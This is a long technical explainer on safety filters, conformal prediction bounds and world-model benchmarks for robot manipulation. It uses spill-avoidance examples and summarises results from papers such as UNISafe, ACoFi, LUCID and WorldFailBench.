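$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}} \max(0,\, m - l(z)) + \frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{failed}} \max(0,\, m + l(z))$$

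On its own, this classifier would react too late. If the arm jerks a full cup, the water may still be inside the cup one step later, but no movement can now stop it from going over the rim. The filter therefore uses a value function that looks ahead:

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\, l(z),\; \max_a V(z') \,\right\}$$

Here $z'$ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action $a$. $V(z)$ is the lowest score the robot will pass through if it acts as safely as it can from $z$ onward, so a negative value means that it can no longer avoid failure. High scores at other times can't make up for a low one, as they could if $V$ were a total reward. This is a learned version of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory.

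An invented example with four states shows how the value differs from the score.

| State of the cup | Score $l$ | Possible next states | Value $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm water | 0.9 | Calm water | 0.9 |
| Fast swing | 0.6 | Calm water after gentle braking, high wave after continuing | min{0.6, 0.9} = 0.6 |
| High wave, still inside the cup | 0.2 | Spill | min{0.2, −1} = −1 |
| Spill | −1 | Spill | −1 |

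While the robot is running, the filter works as follows:

1. The task policy, which can be a planner, a VLA or a person with a remote control, proposes an action.
2. The world model predicts the next latent state.
3. The filter computes the value of that state.
4. If the value is above a threshold, the robot executes the proposed action. Otherwise, it executes the action that leads to the highest value.

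Suppose the arm is in a fast swing and the policy proposes continuing it. The predicted next state is the high wave. Its score of 0.2 looks acceptable, but its value is −1, so the filter replaces the action with gentle braking.

$V$ can't be calculated exactly for a latent state with hundreds of numbers, so Nakamura and colleagues approximated it with reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts. The robot therefore needed no spills to learn from beyond those in its recordings. In their tests, the filter reduced safety violations by 63.6% compared with a policy trained by imitation. On a physical Franka arm, it let a person lift and move an open bag of sweets freely, but corrected motions that would have spilled them.

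### Errors the filter inherits

The value function learns the consequences of actions only from the world model. If the model wrongly predicts that hard braking calms the high wave, that state's value rises from −1 to min{0.2, 0.9} = 0.2, and a filter with a threshold of 0 lets the arm continue its swing. Taking the maximum over actions makes this more likely because it picks the action with the highest predicted safety, so one optimistic error is enough, as with the optimiser's curse. The filter will then also use hard braking as its emergency action.

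*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows such an error with a simulated car. The training data did not cover what happens when the car enters one of two forbidden regions. In the model's rollout, the car entered this region, then jumped to a safe place outside it. A value function trained on such rollouts treats the region as harmless.

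Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly computed value function would assure safety only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. Later methods try to widen the filter's margin where the model is unreliable, and most set that margin with conformal prediction.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to bound the next one, without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution. An engineer measures the model's error on $n$ held-out examples and picks a *miscoverage rate* $\alpha$, the fraction of future errors that may exceed the bound. The bound is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest of the measured errors.

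Suppose nine held-out predictions had errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.4, and $\alpha = 0.2$. The position is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, so the bound is the eighth-smallest error, 0.9. A tenth error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, and it exceeds 0.9 only if it comes ninth or tenth, so the chance that it exceeds the bound is at most 20%.

This argument needs *exchangeability*, which means that the new error was equally likely to come at any place in the list. The argument fails if someone replaces the half-full cups with full ones after the calibration. Errors at successive steps of one movement are not exchangeable either, because each error affects the next.

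*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, drops this assumption and corrects the bound as the errors arrive. After each step, it updates a working rate $\alpha_t$:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the bound and 0 if it did not, and $\lambda$ sets the speed of adaptation. Take the nine errors above, with $\alpha_t = \alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, and suppose the next error is 1.6. It exceeds 0.9, so

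$$\alpha_{t+1} = 0.2 + 0.05\,(0.2 - 1) = 0.16$$

There are now ten recorded errors, and the new position is $\lceil 11 \times 0.84 \rceil = 10$, so the bound rises from 0.9 to 1.6. If the next error had been 0.5, the working rate would have risen to 0.21 and the bound would have stayed at 0.9. One miss lowers the working rate by as much as four hits raise it, so the long-run miss rate settles at one step in five.

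The formal guarantee follows from adding up all the updates. The working rate can't drift far below 0, because the bound then becomes infinite and nothing exceeds it, and it can't drift far above 1 for the opposite reason. The fraction of misses over $T$ steps therefore differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$r_T = \frac{\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha) + \lambda}{T\lambda}$$

which is $17/T$ for the numbers above. This holds for any sequence of errors, but it says little about short tasks. A cup that takes 50 steps to reach the shelf could see misses on up to 54% of them. The guarantee also says nothing about when the misses occur, and they may all come while the cup is above the laptop.

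### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

UNISafe, the filter that Seo and colleagues propose, adds a second kind of failure. An ensemble predicts the next latent state, and the filter measures the networks' disagreement $u$ in a way that leaves out the noise each of them predicts. A state then counts as failed if the classifier says so or if $u$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\tilde l(z, u) = \min\{\, l(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u) \,\}$$

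where $\kappa$ is a scaling factor. Because this score replaces $l$ in the value function, the robot avoids movements that would lead to an unfamiliar state several steps later. A pessimistic penalty like MOPO's makes such states expensive, whereas UNISafe treats them as forbidden.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction on whole recordings, which are easier to treat as exchangeable than single steps. It limits how often the filter mistakes familiar transitions for unfamiliar ones, but it can't limit how many hazards the filter misses, because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar transitions. In a test with a simulated car, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states with the calibrated threshold and 43% with a threshold 0.3 higher.

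In another simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top one on the stack. Each row covers 1,000 starting positions. Incomplete episodes ran out of time before succeeding or failing.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with total variance in place of disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% |

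UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the original filter, but it left more episodes unfinished and intervened many more times. When ordinary noise is also treated as a hazard (last row), there are slightly fewer failures still, but the robot often doesn't finish. On a physical arm playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, and fewer of them failed under UNISafe than under the original filter.

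Like every use of an ensemble, this depends on the networks disagreeing when they are wrong, and *Biased Dreams* found that they may not. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* reports that, in a simulated driving test, disagreement indicated obstacles no better than chance (AUROC 0.52).

### Adapting the threshold from the filter's own mistakes

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents ACoFi, a method that adjusts the safety filter's threshold while the robot runs and keeps the value function fixed. The filter estimates the value $Q$ of taking the proposed action. When the next image arrives, it computes an updated estimate $R$ from the new latent state. If $Q$ was 0.8 and $R$ is 0.5, the filter overrated the action by 0.3. Adaptive conformal inference uses the past differences to set a margin $q$, and the filter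 accepts later actions only if their estimated value exceeds the usual threshold by about $q$.

In a simulated course with obstacles, the learned value fell below zero on 140 of 1,000 steps with a fixed-threshold filter and on 20 with the most cautious version of ACoFi. Both filters also cut the number of goals the car reached per run by more than 80%, from 5.92 with no filter to 1.16 with the fixed threshold and 0.80 with ACoFi.

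These counts come from the learned value function, which is itself being tested, and are not counts of collisions. The guarantee also depends on that function. In the long run, the value of the next state will fall below ACoFi's predicted lower bound on at most a fraction $\alpha$ of steps. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee, and it needs no assumption about the data. If the value function rates a high wave as safe both before and after the new image, $Q$ and $R$ agree and the threshold doesn't change.

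### Measuring the model's error directly

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, go back to the prediction itself. At each step, their filter compares the latent state $\hat z_t$ that the model predicted with the state $z_t$ that the encoder computes from the new image:

$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert$$

Adaptive conformal inference turns these errors into a radius $q_{t+1}$. The filter then looks for the lowest value anywhere within that radius of the next predicted state,

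$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z_{t+1} \rVert \,\le\, \min(q_{t+1},\, q_{\max})} V(z)$$

and uses $\bar V$ in place of $V$ to decide whether to intervene. The cap $q_{\max}$, set beforehand with ordinary conformal prediction on whole recordings, keeps the search away from latent states that correspond to nothing physical. The filter starts with the radius at this cap and usually shrinks it as evidence comes in.

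Suppose a predicted state has a value of 0.7, and the value falls by 0.5 for each unit of distance in the worst direction. With the radius of 0.9 from the example above, the lowest value is 0.25, so a filter with a threshold of 0.15 accepts the action. After the error of 1.6 raises the radius to 1.6, the lowest value is −0.1, and the filter intervenes.

The radius allows for error only in the next prediction. The values of the states inside it come from a function trained on the same faulty model, so they can be wrong about everything that follows. If the model wrongly predicts that high waves settle by themselves, a small radius will contain only states that look safe.

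#### A car on a slippery patch

Cao and Bansal show the difference between the three signals with a simulated car that must steer around obstacles. They trained its world model on 1,500 trajectories, then added a slippery region where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training.

In the reported run, the car entered the slippery region at step 10. UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changed and stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle, because the networks had all learned the same speed. A map of their disagreement showed no noticeable difference between the region and its surroundings. The car also crashed with ACoFi, whose residual stayed at zero for several steps because the updated values suggested that the car was getting safer. The filter that uses the gap between predicted and observed latent states steered the car away in time. That gap rose sharply as soon as the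 car sped up, and the radius grew with it.

This example shows that a prediction error can be obvious in the camera image even when disagreement and value residuals don't detect it. It can't show how often the other methods fail, because it is a single case that Cao and Bansal built to expose their weakness.

#### Tests with a Franka arm

In a more realistic simulation, a Franka arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted trajectories, 1,286 of which were failures. Cao and Bansal tested the filters under normal conditions, and then either changed the length of the model's time step or gave it camera images that were up to four steps old.

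Under normal conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the others. With the disturbances, it had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the original latent filter and ACoFi. UNISafe had the fewest failures with the disturbances, but many of its episodes were incomplete. Its disagreement score kept crossing the threshold, so the safety policy kept taking over and the arm stalled. Incomplete episodes also became more common with Cao and Bansal's filter, partly because the task policy had never learned to resume after an intervention.

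The hardware test used a Franka arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. A tomato outside the bin counted as a failure. The researchers replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings in each of three conditions with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs.

| Condition | Failed recordings that the filters rescued |
|---|---|
| Same kind of movement as in training | Many with all four filters |
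| Sudden, forceful throw | Many with the new filter and UNISafe, few with the original filter and ACoFi |
| Images ten steps old | At least twice as many with the new filter as with any other |

Ten steps take two thirds of a second on this robot, close to the camera-to-motor delay Motubrain reports, so the last condition is realistic. The old images still looked familiar, which may be why disagreement gave no warning. With only 20 failures per condition, the exact ratios are uncertain. The robot also replayed recorded actions whatever happened, so the test can't show whether a task policy could have finished the job after a rescue.

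Searching for the lowest value made the new filter slower. It took 40 milliseconds per step, compared with about 17 or 18 for the others, but this was within the 67 milliseconds available to the robot. A more basic limit is that the filter reacts to errors that have already happened. It can become more conservative after water in a cup starts to slosh more than predicted, but it has no earlier error to react to if the first wrong prediction leads to a spill.

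### Tubes around a plan

A filter corrects somebody else's actions one at a time. *Robust planning* instead builds the margin for error into the plan. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, do this with *tubes*, regions around the planned path that should contain the real path despite the model's errors. Their planner prepares and uses them as follows:

1. Engineers measure the one-step prediction errors on held-out recordings. A second network learns in which directions the errors tend to be large, and conformal prediction sets the size of the resulting error region.
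2. The planner optimises a path together with a feedback controller, which pushes the robot back towards the path when it deviates.
3. It adds up the effects of all the possible errors along the path to get the tube.
4. It accepts only plans whose whole tube satisfies a learned constraint classifier and stays within the region covered by the calibration data.

The feedback controller keeps the tube narrow. If it halves every deviation at each step, errors of 1 mm per step never add up to more than $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 2$ mm, however long the plan.

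The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the real latent states stay inside the tube at every step of the plan. To achieve this, the planner allows a failure probability of only $\delta/T$ at each of $T$ steps. For a 20-step plan with $\delta = 0.1$, that is 0.5% per step, which takes at least 199 held-out transitions to calibrate. With fewer, the error region is infinite.

This statement is much stronger than one about a long-run average, but it requires stronger assumptions. The errors during execution must be exchangeable with those in the calibration set, the error regions used in the plan must cover those along the real path, and the controller must handle every disturbance within the planned regions under a linear approximation of the dynamics. The theorem also applies only to latent states, so whether a tube avoids real obstacles depends on the constraint classifier,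 which Nath and colleagues calibrate separately.

Simulation tests of the planner used 35 starting points and goals per task. The Cube task required the gripper to stay below 9 cm after grasping a cube, and the rope task required two arms to move a rope around an obstacle. "Safe" is the percentage of runs that respected the constraint, and "safe and successful" the percentage that also reached the goal.

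| Method | Cube: safe | Cube: safe and successful | Rope: safe | Rope: safe and successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with tubes | 94.3 | 94.3 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Same constraints without tubes | 30.6 | 27.8 | 69.4 | 61.1 |
| Latent safety filter | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| No constraints | 0.0 | 0.0 | 54.3 | 54.3 |

The comparison with the second row is the most informative because it uses the same model and planner. The filter's score of zero on Cube may be due more to how well its value function was trained for this test than to a general weakness of filters. On a third task, with a two-jointed arm, the filter was as safe as the tubes. On the rope task, the arms reached the goal less often with tubes, in 88.6% of runs, compared with every run without constraints.

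A height limit and a fixed obstacle are simple constraints compared with avoiding a spill. The tests on physical arms used the planner without tubes, and planning took 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per step, which is too slow to respond to sloshing water.

### Planning for bad luck

Tubes mainly guard against the model's errors. A robot can also fail because the world is random or because the camera can't detect a relevant property, such as the friction of a wet cup. The original latent filter averages over such possibilities. If a grip has an 80% chance of holding, with a value of 0.8, and a 20% chance of slipping, with a value of −1, the average value is 0.44 and the filter accepts the action.

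Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, replace the average with a plausible bad case. Their method, LUCID, trains a second network to shift the model's predictions towards failure:

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\, l(z),\; \max_a \min_{d} \mathbb{E}_d[V(z')] \,\right\}$$

The robot picks the safest action $a$, and the opponent then picks the most harmful disturbance $d$ it is allowed. If the opponent is allowed to raise the chance of a slip from 0.2 to 0.6, the expected value of the grip falls to −0.28 and the filter rejects the grip.

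Two limits keep the opponent's changes plausible. The shifted prediction must stay close to the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two probability distributions, and the resulting states must resemble those in the training data. Conformal prediction on held-out trajectories sets both limits.

In a simulated test, a robot arm tilted one block so that another slid off it onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied, and the robot couldn't observe them. The table gives the results of 2,000 runs for each combination of policy and filter.

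| Task policy and filter | Success | Failure | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, no filter | 44% | 54% | 2% |
| Dreamer, original latent filter | 45% | 54% | 1% |
| Dreamer, LUCID without the familiarity limit | 0% | 43% | 57% |
| Dreamer, LUCID | 73% | 19% | 8% |
| Diffusion policy, no filter | 55% | 42% | 3% |
| Diffusion policy, original latent filter | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Diffusion policy, LUCID without the familiarity limit | 0% | 11% | 89% |
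| Diffusion policy, LUCID | 63% | 24% | 13% |

The original filter barely helped here, because it averaged over possible outcomes and so gave too little weight to the dangerous ones. LUCID reduced failures for both policies, although about a fifth to a quarter of runs still failed. It also reduced failures when Seo and Bajcsy held the physical properties constant, so that the only uncertainty left came from the model's errors and what the cameras couldn't see.

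On a physical Franka arm that slid a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, LUCID lowered the failure rate from 44% to 13% when the researchers replayed recorded movements on three spatula surfaces. In a separate test, LUCID chose among eight action chunks proposed by π0.5. Success rose from 35% to 70%, but each method had only 20 trials, so the increase was from 7 successes to 14.

LUCID learns its bad cases before deployment, from variation in the training data, and can't produce an outcome that the world model has never learned to represent. It probably would not have predicted the slippery patch. Cao and Bansal's filter can respond to an unexpected condition like this, but only after the first error. The two methods could complement each other, though neither paper tests them together.

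### What each guarantee covers

All five methods come with a mathematical statement, but none of these statements is about spills or collisions.

| Method | What it guarantees | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| UNISafe | On most familiar trajectories, the filter flags only a small fraction of steps as unfamiliar | New trajectories are exchangeable with the calibration set |
| ACoFi | In the long run, the next learned value falls below its predicted bound on at most a fraction $\alpha$ of steps | None about the data, but the learned value may be wrong |
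| Worst value within a radius | With probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, the prediction error exceeds the radius on at most $\alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + r_T$ of steps | New trajectories are exchangeable with the calibration set |
| Conformal tubes | With probability at least $1-\delta$, the latent state stays in the tube for the whole plan | Errors are exchangeable, the error regions cover the real path and the controller works as designed |
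| LUCID | With a chosen probability, the observed latent distribution stays within the allowed distance of the prediction for a whole trajectory | New trajectories are exchangeable with the calibration set |

The theorem's bound can be weak even when its assumptions hold. In the tomato test, Cao and Bansal used $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\alpha_{\text{traj}} = \alpha_{\text{cal}} = 0.25$. For a 10-second run (150 steps), the bound allows the error to exceed the radius on up to 56% of steps, and even that may fail in a quarter of runs. The evidence that the filter works well comes from experiments, not from this bound.

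A bound on how often the prediction error exceeds a radius does not bound the rate of failures such as collisions or spills. Suppose a robot carries 100 cups for 50 steps each, and the error exceeds the radius on 2% of the 5,000 steps. Those 100 steps could all fall within two trips and cause at most two spills, or they could fall one per trip and cause as many as 100. Even when the error stays within the radius, a step may be unsafe because the values there can be wrong or the safety policy may have no good action left.

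Exchangeability is also doubtful when a filter intervenes, because the intervention takes the robot to states and movements that may be absent from the calibration recordings. Cao and Bansal list this as a limitation, and Seo and Bajcsy warn that their method's coverage may weaken as the opponent pushes predictions away from the calibration data.

### The price of caution

A filter that never lets the robot move would have no failures in most of these tests, so failure rates mean little without the rates of success and incompletion. For example, when LUCID ran without its familiarity limit, its opponent generated predictions of a block falling in ways that no real block could. Every action therefore looked dangerous, and the robot never completed the task.

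The size of the margin matters as much as the method. In a test with a simulated car and random changes in position, LUCID with its calibrated limit misclassified 2% of safe states as unsafe and 7% of unsafe states as safe. Doubling the limit raised the false alarm rate to 73%, and halving it raised the miss rate to 27%. Conformal calibration gave a good compromise here, but an engineer still has to choose $\alpha$, and a robot carrying hot tea past a child needs a different value from one moving sponges.

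Stopping partway through a task is usually better than failing at it. If the arm stops with the cup upright, someone can take the cup away. But stopping isn't always safe, since an emergency stop can tip the water over the rim, and users will be tempted to switch off a filter that often stalls the robot.

### Reliance on the failure classifier

All the filters depend on the classifier $l$, and the tube planner depends on a similar one for its constraints. Since $V(z)$ can't be higher than $l(z)$, a classifier that labels safe states as failures makes the filter stop the robot unnecessarily. Missing failures is worse, because the filter then accepts movements that lead to them. For example, if the classifier gives a positive score to every state with water on the keyboard, $V$ is positive there too. Widening the radius doesn't help if every state within it has a positive score.

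Training the classifier requires recorded failures, such as the 90 in the Jenga experiment or the 150 bad tomato throws. In the block-pulling task, a filter trained only on successful demonstrations, which treated everything else as unfamiliar, failed in 28% of episodes, compared with 20% for UNISafe. Labelled failures therefore add information that a measure of unfamiliarity lacks.

Nath and colleagues calibrate their constraint classifier on images that violate the constraint, so that it wrongly accepts at most a chosen fraction of them. This limit applies to images drawn the same way as the calibration set, but a planner's search may still find the few violations the classifier misses.

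In the cup example, someone would have to record spills of different sizes, from different cups and onto different surfaces, and label each image. The encoder must also preserve information about the water in the latent state, or the classifier can't detect the spill.

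## Testing predicted futures before a robot relies on them

The guarantees for safety filters and tubes don't limit how often a robot spills a cup of water, so engineers have to find that out by testing.

The evidence a test must provide depends on how the robot will use the prediction. Wang and colleagues' survey of world models for embodied intelligence calls a model *plausible* if it preserves the structure of the scene, so that a cup held by the robot stays in one piece and in the gripper. A *controllable* model also predicts how the scene changes with the action, such as the different results of jerking the cup and lifting it gently. An *actionable* model measurably improves what the robot does. If a robot relies on a prediction for safety, its engineers also need to know how often harmful failures still happen.

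### Video quality and success at control

Video quality is the easiest part of a predicted future to measure. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models on RoboTwin 2.0 and averaged 16 measures of their generated videos into one score. The score had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings, 0.600 with how well policies performed when trained on a model's synthetic data, and only 0.360 with success when the model planned the robot's actions.

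The correlation of 0.36 is very uncertain because only six models were tested on planning. It is compatible with true values from about −0.6 to 0.9. The low success rates are firmer evidence that good video isn't enough. The highest rates among the six models were 20% for adjusting a bottle and 35% for ringing a bell, compared with 77% and 66% for the VLA π0.5.

The score also combines how good a video looks with how closely it follows the given action, and the two can differ widely. Veo 3.1, a commercial video generator from Google, scored 0.66 for image quality and 0.12 for the accuracy of the arm's path. Ctrl-World scored 0.35 and 0.48. The comparison is a little unfair, since Ctrl-World received the robot's actions and Veo received only a text instruction, but it shows that a sharp video can still show the wrong motion.

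*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well predictions followed the given actions, separately from visual quality, by comparing the predicted view with the real view after the same actions. In a task where an agent moves through a simulated building to identify an object, success rose with this measure, while high visual quality did not guarantee success. Manipulation tasks, which involve contact, were harder. Across four of these tasks, a vision-language model succeeded in 44.5% of 200 episodes by itself and in 46.5% with the best world model, a gain of four episodes. A weaker policy improved much more with the same world model, from 24.0% to 44.7%, so the result also depends on which model proposes the actions.

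A predicted future may still be inadequate even if the arm in it follows its commands. *DreamX-Phi 1.0* (DreamX Team, 2026) describes a model that ranked first on one track of a WorldArena challenge in August 2026, and warns that a convincing rollout can still move the wrong arm or lose the object.

*WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to a physical two-armed robot. The table gives success rates in per cent for six world models that planned the robot's actions.

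| World model | Adjusting a bottle (simulator) | Ringing a bell (simulator) | Pouring water (real) | Wiping a table (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaWorld | 6 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Genie Envisioner | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| TesserAct | 1 | 35 | 0 | 30 |
| Vidar | 2 | 19 | 30 | 10 |
| Wan 2.2 | 12 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| CogVideoX | 8 | 16 | 0 | 50 |

Success in the simulator predicted success on the robot poorly. Vidar was among the worst models at adjusting a bottle but the best at pouring water. The physical tests had only 10 to 20 trials per condition, so the models' ranking could easily change, but four of the six never poured the water successfully.

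### Testing other policies inside a world model

Engineers can also use a world model to test a policy that makes no predictions itself, without having to reset objects or clean up spills between trials. The policy receives an image and chooses actions, the world model predicts the images that follow, and the policy chooses its next actions from those. At the end, a person or a vision-language model checks whether the task succeeded in the predicted video.

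To check the test bench, researchers run the same policies on a real robot or in a conventional simulator and compare the success rates. The Pearson correlation is 1 if the predicted and real rates lie exactly on a rising line. The *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, looks at the order of the $n$ policies:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j\, |R_i - R_j| \cdot v_{ij}$$

Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the world model ranks policies $i$ and $j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies really succeed 90%, 60% and 50% of the time and the model predicts 50%, 20% and 30%. The model swaps the last two, whose real success rates differ by 0.1, so the MMRV is $(0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 \approx 0.07$. This is a good score, even though every prediction is at least 20 points too low.

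### The Veo study

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin, Du and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports the largest check of this kind on real robots in this literature. The researchers further trained the video model Veo 2 on robot recordings to predict what four cameras will see when the robot moves through a given series of poses. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 trials on ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot.

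The first test used familiar conditions. Eight versions of a VLA attempted five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box or a snack bar into a lunch bag. There were 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some instructions were rephrased, misspelled or in other languages. Each imagined episode lasted 8 seconds, and people judged the videos. The success rates in the world model ranked the eight versions accurately and correlated strongly with the real success rates, but were lower.

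For the second test, Choromanski and colleagues changed the scenes with an image editor and then rebuilt the edited scenes on real tables. They changed the background, added a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or replaced the object to be moved with an unfamiliar one. For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that a new object would do the most harm, a new background less, and the toys the least. The MMRV was 0.06 and the correlation was 0.86. The correlation is limited evidence because it covers only four kinds of change, and four unrelated pairs of numbers would produce one at least that high about 7% of the time. The predicted rates were again too low.

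The videos also showed why many of the failures happened. For example, a policy told to put a pink brush in a bowl reached for a familiar banana instead.

For the safety tests, language models generated scenes containing a hazard, each with a request that could be dangerous depending on how the robot carried it out. In one scene, a person's hand was near a red block and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" In the prediction, the robot touched the hand as it reached for the block. In another, the predicted robot closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still on the keyboard, which could break the screen. When Choromanski and colleagues recreated these scenes with props, the real robot did the same.

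This is a good way to discover dangerous behaviour without endangering anyone. But the study gives selected examples and doesn't report how many dangerous behaviours the model missed or falsely predicted, so it can't be used to estimate how often the robot would hurt someone. Finding no unsafe behaviour in such a search would also be weak evidence that the robot is safe. The researchers acknowledge that contact with small objects is hard to simulate, and they show a video in which an object appears from nowhere.

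### Correct rankings and wrong failure rates

A policy with a real failure rate $f$ can fail in the world model for two reasons. The model may reproduce a real failure, which happens in a fraction $s$ of cases, or it may invent a failure in a fraction $u$ of the runs that would really succeed. The predicted failure rate is then

$$\hat f = s f + u(1-f) = u + (s-u) f$$

If $s$ and $u$ are the same for every policy and $s$ is larger than $u$, the ranking is always right and the Pearson correlation is 1. The level can still be far off. Take a model that reproduces 80% of failures and invents one in 1% of successful runs:

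| Real failure rate | Predicted failure rate | Share of predicted failures that are invented |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32.6% | 2% |
| 20% | 16.8% | 5% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 93% |

This model can help engineers compare bad policies, but it is almost useless for judging a good one. When a policy's real failure rate is 0.1%, the model overstates that rate more than tenfold. And if the model has never learned that a wet cup slips, it won't simulate that failure no matter how many runs the engineers generate.

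In *ProWorld* (2026), the model's predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.95 with the real ones over 12 pairs of policy and task. The fitted line was $0.82x + 10.53$, where $x$ is the real rate in per cent, so a policy that succeeds 20% of the time appears to succeed 27% of the time, and one that never fails appears to fail in 7% of runs. Adding failures to the training data had improved the line from $0.76x + 18.41$, which is the improvement that matters most for safety, but had raised the correlation only from 0.93 to 0.95.

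The direction of the error isn't predictable either. The Veo model understated success, but when Shang and colleagues tested five versions of π0.5 in two world models, both world models overstated it. The results from one of them, Ctrl-World, still correlated strongly with the simulator's, but in the *ProWorld* tests Ctrl-World's correlation was only 0.33. A world model that is useful for testing one set of tasks and policies may not be useful for another.

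### Failures at the wrong moment

In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined whether policies fail the same way inside a world model as outside it. They ran five policies on 20 tasks in the RoboTwin simulator, 50 times each, and repeated the runs in seven world models. They also ran the simulator a second time to see how much the results vary by chance.

| Comparison with the first simulator runs | Seven world models | Second simulator runs |
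|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | −0.307 to 0.597 | 0.942 |
| Correlation of the stage at which policies fail | −0.123 to 0.095 | 0.903 |
| Average error in how often each type of failure occurs | 15.9 to 33.5 points | 6.1 points |

These correlations are much lower than *ProWorld*'s, partly because this test is harder. It compares policies within each task, whereas *ProWorld* pools results from several tasks, and a model can get a fairly high correlation on pooled results just by distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones.

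In one task, the robot had to arrange blocks by size. In the simulator, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of episodes and while placing it in 16%. In the world model DreamDojo, it failed while grasping in 6% and while placing in 46%. An engineer who trusted DreamDojo would work on placing, even though the policy failed more often at grasping in the simulator.

The benchmark also covers cases where a small change in conditions makes a policy fail. When the researchers turned a bottle from −60° to −80°, a policy's real success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Across 60 such pairs, the models understated the change in 400 of 420 comparisons. The researchers had picked these pairs for their large drops, so an imperfect model would tend to understate them. Even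 so, the average errors ranged from 46 to 72 points, depending on the model and the kind of change, and errors that large could hide the difference between a cup that is safe to carry and one that is a little too full.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

Suppose the robot carries a cup past the laptop 300 times without a spill. If the true spill rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

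$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If a robot completes 300 trials without a spill, we can be 95% confident that its spill rate is at most about 1%. At 100 cups a day, a 1% rate would still average one spill a day. When no trial fails, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The hours below assume two minutes per trial, including resetting the scene.

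| Upper bound on the spill rate | Trials needed with no spill | Trials needed with one spill | Hours with no spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 1,000 |

The independence of the trials matters as much as their number. If the 300 trials consist of ten cups carried 30 times each, and a given cup either always spills or never does, the test gives only ten independent results. The upper bound on the share of cups that spill is then 26%. Any change to the model, the planner or the cost function also makes the old trials weaker evidence about the new system.

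Replacing most of these trials with a million imagined runs would make the sampling error tiny, but it would not change $s$ or $u$. To measure them for a failure that happens once in 1,000 trips, engineers would need many real examples of that failure, and collecting those takes the real trials they had hoped to avoid. The judge that decides whether an imagined run succeeded also makes errors. In WorldFailBench, an audit found that when two AI models agreed on whether a video showed success, people agreed with them 97% of the time. An error rate of 3% is acceptable for comparing policies that fail half the time, but it is 30 times a failure rate of 0.1%.

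### A sequence of tests

These results suggest starting with tests that need few resources and can reject a bad model early, then using the robot only for questions that require physical trials.

Engineers should first test the model's predictions on recordings it has not seen, including failures. The predictions should be more accurate than a copy of the current image. Engineers should score moments of contact separately, because long stretches of easy motion would otherwise dominate the average. They should also check calibration separately for full cups and dry objects, and give the model several different actions from the same starting image.

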